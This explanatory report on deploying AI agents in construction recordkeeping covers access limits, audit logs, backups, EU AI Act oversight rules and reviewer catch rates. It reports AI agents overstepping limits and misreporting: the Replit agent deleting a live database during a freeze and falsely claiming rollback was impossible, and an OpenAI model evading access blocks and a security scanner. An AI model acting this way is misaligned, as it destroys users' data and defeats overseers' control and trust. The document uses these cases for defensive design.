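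The test may be harder than a broker's daily work because importers tend to ask for rulings when a classification is doubtful. But it may also be easier in that a ruling usually describes the product carefully, while an invoice may contain only a part number and the word "steel". Stronger models have come out since September 2025, so the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

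An importer also needs the same product to get the same code every time, and a higher score wouldn't guarantee that, because agents can give different results on repeated attempts. If an agent gave identical girders one code in March and another in June, the contractor would have trouble explaining both codes.

### Why freight came first

Agents took over C.H. Robinson's quotes and orders sooner than customs entries, partly because the possible losses are smaller. A bad quote usually costs the company part of its profit on one shipment, which it can weigh against the time saved on thousands of others. A wrong tariff code can cost the customer several times the unpaid duty. The need for a binding decision doesn't explain the difference, because quotes and orders commit C.H. Robinson just as a customs entry commits an importer.

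Freight errors are easier to find than customs filing errors. A driver who arrives with the wrong trailer will call somebody within minutes, and the company can use the complaint to correct the agent. If a tariff code is wrong and nobody questions it for a year, the agent may have used it on every similar shipment. The importer also can't assume a code is right because nobody has questioned it.

The licensing rules are another obstacle. A software company doesn't need a customs broker's license to sell a tool that answers emails about trucks, but it may need one to sell a tool that fills in its customers' customs entries. This mainly restricts outside suppliers, so it doesn't explain why a company with its own licensed brokers would move slowly.

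Money may be part of the reason C.H. Robinson automated truck freight before customs work. Full and shared truckloads brought in about 61 percent of its adjusted gross profits in 2025, compared with about 5 percent for customs, so starting with trucks made commercial sense whatever the law required. That could change, since its adjusted gross profits from customs grew by 24 percent in a year. The tasks listed in the company's March announcement don't include tariff classification or customs entry, though its brokers may use AI tools it hasn't described.

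For the load of girders, an agent working for a licensed broker could still do much of the preparation. It could compare the invoice with the packing list, ask the fabricator how finished the steel is, and find CBP rulings on similar products. The broker would then have the relevant facts on one page when choosing the code. Another agent could move the truck's appointment from 1 p.m. back to 7 a.m. without further approval once the superintendent had confirmed the time.

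## The Replit database deletion and limits on write access

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The agent said the recovery feature wouldn't work, and the user got his data back only because he tried it anyway. A contractor could create the same risk by giving an agent write access to the only live copy of a safety log, with nothing but an instruction to stop it from changing or deleting entries.

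### Nine days with a coding agent

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. What is publicly known comes mostly from his posts at the time, an article on SaaStr's website and statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

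Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its data. According to Fortune (2025), he had also instructed the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr reports that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters and that the agent kept changing code anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes the same number from a video in which Lemkin also described a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created. It isn't clear whether the eleven warnings were about the code changes or the fictional data.

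Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the live database was gone. It had held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent had deleted them by running a command that its permissions allowed. At the time, Replit's apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and SaaStr admits its team had never considered that they might work this way.

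When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked because its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action even when the reason is false. Empty results could still have contributed. An agent that searches for a safety log under the wrong project number also gets no results, and it might then create a replacement for a log that was never missing.

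### The rollback that worked

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't bring the database back because it had destroyed every version. By 19 July he had tried one anyway, and it worked. (Fast Company, which the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, credits Replit with recovering the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it himself.)

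The Stack, in a more sceptical account, points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Replit (2025) had advertised new ways to view an app's earlier versions in May, and Neon, whose database technology made this possible, explained that each checkpoint saved the data as well as the code. SaaStr says the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation, which may be why its answer was wrong. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

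Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, made restoring easier, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The Register reports that on 20 July Lemkin complained that the agent had violated another freeze seconds after he posted that freezes were impossible to enforce.

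A few days after the Replit deletion, Vanlightly, a software engineer, came across another case, in which the coding agent Gemini CLI had deleted a user's files.

Much of the Replit case applies to project records. A safety log may have only one live copy, and an agent may describe its own work on the log falsely. A contractor may also need to freeze the log, for instance after an accident, when its lawyer tells everyone not to change it. An agent is less likely to have the direct write access that Replit's agent had if the contractor uses a product like Procore's Datagrid, which is supposed to stage every change for a person to approve. The consequences could be worse, though. Lemkin briefly lost the use of some contacts, whereas a crew may enter a trench because of an entry in the safety log.

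### Stronger models with the same problem

Models have since become much better at long tasks, but some still do things that nobody authorized. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company was testing internally on a public programming challenge. The model was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the challenge's rules and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point.

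A contractor could easily create the same conflict. For example, a safety manager might tell an agent to leave incident reports as drafts, and the agent might then retrieve a company manual with instructions to send every incident report to the owner the same day. If the agent can send email, only its interpretation of the two conflicting instructions prevents it from sending the report.

OpenAI also describes how the model tried to get other systems' private solutions by disguising a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The company paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,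 and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. A contractor probably wouldn't rate it as low severity if an agent tried to delete the whole safety log and failed only because of a slow connection.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting when a task became hard. An agent like that might finish more of a contractor's paperwork, but it might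 also do paperwork that nobody had requested.

Newer models are sometimes better at staying within their authorized scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does this better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's evaluation of its own product, but it is consistent with the decision to hold back the next version, because this behavior can improve in one release and get worse in another. A contractor often doesn't choose which model its software vendor installs, so the limits on an agent need to work even if the next model is more likely to exceed its scope.

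### Keeping an agent out of the live log

Suppose a contractor wants an agent to help with its safety log. Each morning the agent reads the site's photos and messages, prepares entries on inspections and hazards, and suggests corrections to old entries.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs. It needs to read the log and add drafts, but not to delete anything, open other projects' logs or change who can see an entry. Lemkin's agent could have built screens for a contacts database with a few invented contacts and no access to the real ones. For a safety log, the easiest way to apply the principle is to give the agent its own account instead of the permissions of whoever runs it, as Procore does.

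SaaStr recommends giving agents minimal permissions at first and adding more as they prove reliable. That makes sense if they have proved reliable at the same kind of action the new permission allows. Writing 200 good drafts doesn't show whether an agent can safely delete duplicates. Two entries on the same trench may look like duplicates when one records a morning inspection that found a crack and the other an afternoon inspection that found it repaired.

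If the agent had been able to write only to a separate draft database, the same command would not have destroyed Lemkin's live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. The safety log's agent could work the same way, with a person moving each accepted entry into the live log. Lemkin's team later went further by keeping its core content on an older website, so that a failure of the AI-built one can't destroy it, as SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* explains.

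Separation has weak points, and Replit's documentation shows two that a contractor should look for:

- **Publishing can delete live data.** When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the test database also reach the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the software drops the data in it. In a safety log, an agent might rename "corrective action" to "follow-up", and a manager who approved this as a tidier form could empty that field in every past entry. The approval request should show how many entries would lose text, and Replit's option of trying the change on a temporary copy first would be worth imitating.
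- **A copy may not be separate.** Under Replit's older system, someone who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after the deletion. Contractors often set up a new project by copying an old one. If the copied agent keeps its old connection, it could write the new site's inspections into the old site's log.

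Separating test and live databases also doesn't stop an agent from inventing records. If the Replit agent had put its 4,000 fictional people in a test database and Lemkin had published them, they would have entered the live database. A fabricated inspection record is harder to notice than a deleted one because the log looks complete.

### A freeze that software enforces

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that the model received as text, along with the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation. The model then produced a command that contradicted it. Adding more capital letters would still have left the freeze as text that the model could contradict. With a database restriction, a separate program checks each command and refuses any that the account isn't allowed to run, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten.

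An administrator would freeze the safety log after an accident by removing the agent account's permission to write to it. The log's own software should enforce this, because restricting only the agent's list of tools might leave the agent another route to the log, such as a spreadsheet that synchronises with it. Administrators should test the freeze by trying to save an entry from the agent's account.

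OpenAI's model found a way around a restriction in software, so enforcement can fail too. But it took an hour, which is long enough for someone to intervene if the software raises an alert. If an agent tries to edit a frozen log, the software should therefore alert a person and stop the agent, instead of returning an error and letting it try something else. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists stronger isolation, reduced privileges and better log collection among the changes that OpenAI outlined in August 2026.

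### Records of what the agent did

Lemkin learned what had happened largely by asking the agent that had deleted the database. He said the agent had already been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that its statement about the rollback was wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own actions suggest that a better model won't necessarily report what it did accurately.

A firm needs an audit log, which the surrounding software writes and the agent can't edit. For the safety log, it should record:

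- each tool call, including those that the software refused
- the time, the agent's account and the person who started the task
- the text of the entry before and after the change
- who approved the change, and what that person saw

It matters who writes such a record. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, checkpoints come with AI-generated descriptions of what the agent accomplished. These help users find the right version, but they are not an independent account. If the agent changed "crack in north wall" to "north wall inspected" and described this as a formatting correction, a manager reading only the descriptions would miss the change, though comparing the two texts would reveal it immediately.

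The agent should have no permission to delete the audit log, and ideally neither should the superintendent whose work appears in it. SaaStr also calls for every AI action to be logged and reversible. A contractor can log every action but cannot always make it reversible.

### Getting the log back

Replit already had one limit in place, version history, which made it possible to recover Lemkin's data. A safety log needs a separate history for each entry. Suppose an agent deletes 30 entries at 10 a.m. and someone notices at 4 p.m. Restoring the entire log to 9:59 brings back the 30 entries but removes everything added since. With a history for each entry, someone can restore the 30 and leave the rest alone.

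How long the history lasts also matters. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, its live databases can be restored to a state up to seven days old on one plan and up to 28 days old on the more expensive ones. That is enough to undo a deletion someone notices the next morning, but not a change to an inspection entry that nobody reads until a lawyer asks for it a year later. A US employer has to keep its injury log for five years, so 28 days of history would cover very little of the time in which someone could discover an error.

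A restoration may also recover less than people expect. Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database doesn't restore the app's code. A restored safety log might include the text of an inspection but not its photos, if those are stored in another system. When two systems have to match, the order of the restoration steps can also matter.

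The only way to find out whether a backup works is to restore it. Lemkin's rollback worked, but he first tried it after he had lost his data and the agent had wrongly told him a rollback was impossible. Every quarter, a contractor could restore last month's safety log to a separate copy. Someone would then check the number of entries, open a few photos, confirm the names and times, and note how long the process took. This person should follow written instructions rather than ask the agent whether the backup is good. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to delete the backups, because one bad command could then remove both the log and its backups.

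### When someone has already acted

OpenAI closed its model's public post quickly, but other participants in the challenge had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, including one by another company's model.

Restoring project records has the same limit. Suppose an agent saves "air tested, safe to enter" at 6:50 a.m. for a trench that nobody has tested. The superintendent reads the entry to the crew at 7:00, and the crew is in the trench when the safety manager notices the mistake at 7:40. Restoring the previous version takes a few seconds, but it doesn't undo the crew's exposure to untested air.

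| What has already happened | What restoring the log leaves unchanged | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has heard the briefing | The crew's belief that the air is safe | Get everyone out, test the air and brief them again |
| The owner has read a notice | The owner's copy, and any plans based on it | Send a correction and ask what the owner has done |
| A regulator has received a report | The report in the regulator's files | Send the regulator a correction |
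| Another firm's software has copied the entry | The copy | Find out who has it and have them correct it |

To do any of this quickly, the contractor needs to know who received the entry. The safety log should record who opened it, which briefing used it and which other systems copied it, because an ordinary version history records only the changes.

Restoring the old text can make matters worse, because removing the false entry also removes the evidence of what the superintendent told the crew at seven o'clock. As with the injury log, it is better to line out the false entry and add the correction with its own time and author. An investigator could then see that the log was wrong for 50 minutes and who relied on it.

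If the safety log's software emails new entries to the owner and the subcontractors, an agent with no messaging tool can still send them a message by saving an entry, and rolling back the log will not recall the emails.

Delaying these emails for half an hour would give someone time to catch a mistake, but it would also delay real warnings. If an agent wrongly reports a gas leak, the crew may lose an hour's work, so the software can send that warning immediately. But an entry that declares a trench safe should reach nobody until the competent person who tested the air has confirmed it.

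## Human oversight rules and how well reviewers catch errors

Most safeguards for AI agents end with a person reading and approving a draft. The European Union, a global body of surveyors and American engineering boards all call for human checks on some AI-assisted work, but none specifies how many errors the checker must catch. In two recent experiments, people caught at most about a third of the errors that researchers planted in AI output. Comparing each draft with its sources seems to help most, but it takes time that a superintendent may not have.

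### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, normally the company that develops and sells the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the software or specify measures for the customer to take.

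As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, notes that it can lead people either to accept something false or to overlook a problem that the AI missed. A superintendent makes the first mistake by approving "air tested" for an untested trench, and a safety manager makes the second by reading out a bulletin that doesn't mention the heater. The study also describes the opposite bias, in which people rate a text lower because they believe an AI wrote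 it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors. A vendor might argue that a line above the approve button saying "AI can make mistakes" partly meets the requirement. The Act requires two competent people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face.

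The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the customer that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

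For a contractor, authority and support may be the hardest of these to provide. A site clerk who can't reject a draft the project director wants sent has no real authority, and a reviewer with 200 drafts to read in an hour has too little support.

Deployers who control the system's automatically generated logs must keep them for at least six months, which is a short period for construction disputes. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

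A contractor that builds its own agent may have the provider's duties as well. The AI Act's definitions of a provider and of putting a system into service cover an organisation that develops a system and uses it itself under its own name, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Three agents and the high-risk list

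Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Construction records aren't among them, so an agent that drafts daily logs is probably outside Articles 14 and 26. A log normally lists who was on site, but listing people isn't evaluating them. The European Commission gives the similar example of software that tracks parcels and tells an employee when one leaves its expected route. The Commission considers this software outside the employment category because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

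An agent that keeps daily logs would be high-risk if a contractor used it to score individual carpenters. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The Commission's examples include a logistics company's scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings, then gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. An agent that assigned electricians this way would be high-risk. It would be easier to argue that an agent falls outside the list if it considered only who was available and held the right licence.

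An AI system can still be classed as high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The Commission counts an applicant-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. It gives the same classification to a platform that ranks self-employed service providers. An AI agent that ranks contractors for a project owner mostly judges companies, but it could be high-risk if some of the contractors are self-employed individuals.

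Annex III also includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test under the Commission's draft guidelines is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. An agent that controlled the lights around a contractor's roadworks would probably be high-risk too. Software that checks photos of newly installed electricity meters and recommends corrections is not high-risk, which suggests that most agents reviewing construction quality aren't either.

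Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It treats software that detects heavy objects on a weak bridge as high-risk, although it describes the software as an additional safeguard that isn't needed to manage the bridge. It treats software that warns a control centre of a coming power cut as not high-risk, partly because the software is only one precaution among several. A firm that installs a warning system on a bridge or a power line would be wise to get legal advice before relying on either example.

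| Agent | High-risk? | What could change the answer | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts daily logs | Probably not | Using the logs to score individual workers | None under Articles 14 and 26 |
| Assigns work by past behaviour, or evaluates workers | Yes | Removing the behavioural data and the evaluation | 2 December 2027 |
| Directly protects the safe operation of a road or utility | Yes | Limiting it to forecasts or maintenance advice | 2 December 2027 |

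These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For high-risk systems in certain regulated products, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, since the amended Act leaves such AI to the EU's machinery regulation.

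If a system is already on the market or in service when the duties for it start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A contractor that starts using a worker-ranking agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time. But vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, and it isn't obvious when this counts as a significant change.

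The high-risk list leaves out some dangerous uses. An agent that writes safety bulletins for a trench crew has no obvious place on it, although an omission from a bulletin could kill someone. Under the 2026 amendments, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. But to be high-risk, it must also help run critical infrastructure or belong to a type of product that needs outside certification, and a written briefing does neither.

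### Rules for surveyors and engineers

Professional rules apply to some of the work that the AI Act leaves out. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members' work includes inspecting buildings and managing construction costs. The standard has applied to members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It covers any AI output with a material impact on a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

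A named and qualified surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on whether each such output is reliable enough for its purpose. The decision must state the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce the concerns, and how they affect the output's reliability. If a quantity surveyor used an agent to summarise 60 subcontractors' claims, the decision might record that the agent had trouble with scanned pages and that the surveyor checked those claims by hand.

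Writing such a decision for every output would be slow when there are many, so for automated or high-volume work the standard requires firms to check random samples at regular intervals instead. It doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

Firms must also keep a register of their AI systems that lists each one's purpose, start date and next review date. They must update a separate register of AI risks at least every quarter. They must tell clients in writing before using AI on their work. Before buying a system, a firm must ask the vendor in writing about matters such as the system's training data and the vendor's liability. If the vendor doesn't answer, the firm must record the resulting risks.

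Under an older rule for American engineers, an engineer who puts a seal on a drawing takes professional responsibility for it. In North Carolina, an engineer may seal a drawing only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. A revised drawing of a structural beam usually needs a seal, but a daily log does not.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) applies this rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The engineer must have the authority to change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final product. Only approving a finished drawing, as an agent's usual approval step allows, would therefore not be enough. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without AI.

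That ability helps engineers find omissions. An engineer who calculates the loads on a beam independently may find one that the agent left out, which is harder to notice when reading the agent's calculation. The guidelines also say to use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. This would be difficult for an agent that searches thousands of project files.

Other states may be less strict. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which represents the state licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that calls for independent checks of AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes the statement on to licensees but notes that it isn't part of Idaho's law or rules.

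| Rule | Who checks | What they check | What they must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People with competence, training, authority and support | How the system operates, and whether to override or stop it | The system's logs, for at least six months |
| RICS standard | A named surveyor | Whether each output is reliable, or a random sample of high-volume outputs | The decision on reliability, a list of AI systems and a list of risks |
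| North Carolina guidelines | The engineer in responsible charge | The input data, the work in progress and the final product | Inputs, outputs, calculations, methods and validation |

A firm could meet all these record-keeping duties and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Likewise, an executive in the United States could certify an injury log and still miss most of the errors in it. To know whether a check works, someone has to test it on documents with known errors.

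### How many errors people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of how well reviewers catch errors. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

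Reviewers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. They rejected about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, whereas a superintendent may read more carefully when the entry concerns his own crew. Still, the decline was large enough to be a good reason not to put an important approval at the end of a long list of routine ones.

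Physicians did somewhat better with documents in their own field. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and found omissions about as often as factual mistakes, so people may not be especially bad at noticing what is missing. That result may not extend to records of trench work, where the missing fact could be something nobody on site has written down.

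No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors superintendents or project managers catch in an agent's drafts. Even if they caught errors at the same rate as the physicians, about seven in ten would reach the construction project's record, which would be worrying.

Data on approvals in ordinary use are easier to find but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some may prefer a different plan, but they are clearly reading the plans. A contractor could therefore ask a superintendent to approve one set of changes to a log, with the important ones at the top, instead of 15 separate edits.

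### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Researchers have more often tested AI models as reviewers, usually by planting errors in research papers. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) compared several AI systems on the same psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied how obvious the errors were, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one AI checker on different kinds of mistakes. Fox and colleagues removed facts from notes of medical consultations and tested whether AI reviewers noticed.

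| Study | Documents | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 100 | 30% by the worst system, 71% by the best |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Astrophysics and machine-learning papers | 357 | 57–73% of subtle errors by the strongest systems, under 5% of even blatant ones by the weakest |
| *To Err Is Human* | AI papers | 90 | 60% |
| Fox and colleagues | Clinical notes | 293 omissions | 25–37% by the two best methods |

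AI systems differ greatly in how well they catch errors, so a vendor's statement that "a second AI checks every draft" means little without a test of that AI. Performance also depends on the kind of error. The checker in *To Err Is Human* caught 67 percent of mistakes in formulas but 54 percent of wrong cross-references, which are a common danger in subcontracts.

Omissions were the hardest errors for AI reviewers to catch. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. Fox and colleagues tried eight ordinary ways of asking a model to find problems, and none made it reliably flag notes with omissions more often than perfect notes. Rewording the question and taking a vote among several answers didn't fix this. The researchers suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing in the text to check.

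### An illustration with 200 drafts a week

Suppose an agent prepares 200 drafts a week for a contractor, 5 percent of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors. Each week, reviewers would stop seven of the ten wrong drafts and miss three, so about 150 would reach the record over a year. These figures are invented, and the 70 percent catch rate is higher than the experiments on people found.

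The table shows how the result changes, assuming one error in each wrong draft. The figures are averages, so an actual week could be better or worse.

| Change | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Twice as many drafts, with reviewers equally careful | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Twice as many drafts, with half as long for each | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Four of the ten errors are omissions, and reviewers catch one of those | 10 | 52% | About 5 |
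| Reviewers catch errors at about the physicians' rate | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| A better agent, with reviewers who now trust it too much | 4 | 25% | 3 |

Much of the danger in higher volumes comes from having less time to review each draft. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend three minutes on each of 200 drafts but only 90 seconds on each of 400. The 50 percent in the table is a guess at how the shorter review time would affect the share of errors caught, but it shows how doubling the drafts could more than triple the errors missed.

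In the last row, the contractor bought a much better agent, but accuracy did not improve because the contractor's reviewers became less careful. The contractor also has fewer chances to notice this, since the reviewers now reject only one draft a week.

Approval rates alone can't reveal this problem. In the original example, reviewers who catch most of the errors still approve 96.5 percent of drafts, almost exactly the approval rate for requests in Claude Code.

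### Checking a draft against its sources

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) studies how to measure the time AI saves, and it includes a test of checking drafts against their sources. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-drafted briefs about companies and could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. The test had only 25 defective drafts for each number of look-ups, and the reviewer wasn't human. Even so, people probably need the sources too, because a wrong figure can look just like a correct one.

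The reviewer's instructions in *Counting the Bandages* counted a look-up as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. A full check of nine look-ups therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average when more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes).

With those figures, fully checking all 200 drafts would barely be worthwhile, since it would take 90 hours a week and save 100 by preventing ten errors. The result depends heavily on how serious the errors are. If a mistake took only one hour to fix, a full check would be worthwhile only if at least 45 percent of drafts were wrong. For a delay notice that protects a $168,000 claim, the same check would be worthwhile even if errors were very rare.

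Checking a draft against its source also helps catch omissions, provided that the reviewer starts with the source rather than the draft. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript of a consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version correctly flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Another correctly flagged 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent, and it also named the missing fact. Both versions missed most omissions, and they did worst when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

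For a daily log, the agent's software could list every fact in the foreman's texts and the delivery tickets and mark the ones missing from the draft. The superintendent would then see "pump broke down at 11:20, not in log" and could decide whether to add it.

If the first version performed equally well on the 200 drafts, and all ten errors were omissions, it would still wrongly flag about 12 drafts a week and correctly flag about four. A superintendent who found that three out of four warnings were wrong might start dismissing them unread.

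*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can't find an omission from the output alone, because nothing in the document points to what is missing, so the reviewer has to redo the work. That may be too strong for a short document, since an experienced superintendent can notice that a daily log doesn't mention the crew. The physicians who found omissions presumably also had some idea of what a complete message should contain. But the argument is right about omissions of anything the reader wouldn't expect to see.

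A list of facts taken from the files can't supply a fact that the files never contained, which may be the case with the heater in the trench.

### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each independently caught 70 percent of errors, together they would miss 9 percent, leaving about one error a week instead of three. Litvak's results offer some support for this, because pooling every AI system's findings raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But pooling findings also pools false alarms, which he didn't measure. In *To Err Is Human*, where people checked the AI's findings, 17 percent of the 316 reported mistakes weren't genuine.

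Different reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The human testers had rejected only six of those 116, or 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of all the commands. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

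This suggests giving the second reviewer information that the first doesn't have, as well as the draft. A project engineer could check a log's quantities against delivery tickets while the superintendent checks its account of what happened on site. Two people who read the same text may also each rely on the other to catch errors.

A firm may be tempted to replace a second reviewer with an agent. In an ethics case from NSPE, an American society of professional engineers, an engineer had relied on a mentor to check draft reports. After the mentor retired, the engineer used AI to draft a report and design documents. The AI could help with the writing, but it didn't replace the mentor's review.

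### Planted errors

A contractor can measure its own reviewers by occasionally adding a draft with a known error, as the researchers did. Two a week for 25 weeks would give 50 tests. If the reviewers caught 35, their estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve everything.

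The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that most systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a test that used only obviously wrong quantities of concrete would overstate the reviewers' ability to catch errors. Some tests should remove a fact instead of changing one. The software must also withdraw each planted error automatically if the reviewer approves it. For safety documents, a separate exercise with copies of old drafts would be better, so that a false "air tested" entry can't reach a crew.

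These studies show that planted errors can measure attention, but they don't test whether planting errors improves it. *Counting the Bandages* gives slight evidence that information about errors helps, because its AI reviewer looked up more lines when truthfully told that more of the drafts were wrong. Telling superintendents how often the agent has recently made mistakes in each kind of entry would be easy to try, and more specific than a general warning about automation bias.

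### Sampling low-risk work

The RICS standard allows firms to check random samples of high-volume work. Sampling helps estimate how often an agent makes mistakes but does little to prevent them. If 10 of a contractor's 200 weekly drafts contain errors and it checks 20 drafts, the sample will contain one of those errors on average, and none in about a third of weeks. Even 60 correct drafts in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since one with a 5 percent error rate would produce such a run about one time in 20.

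Checking only a sample of the lower-risk drafts gives reviewers more time for the important ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 weekly drafts could affect safety, payments or legal rights. A reviewer with ten hours a week could spend nine of them on these 20 drafts, at 27 minutes each, and use most of the remaining hour to check 18 of the other 180 for three minutes each.

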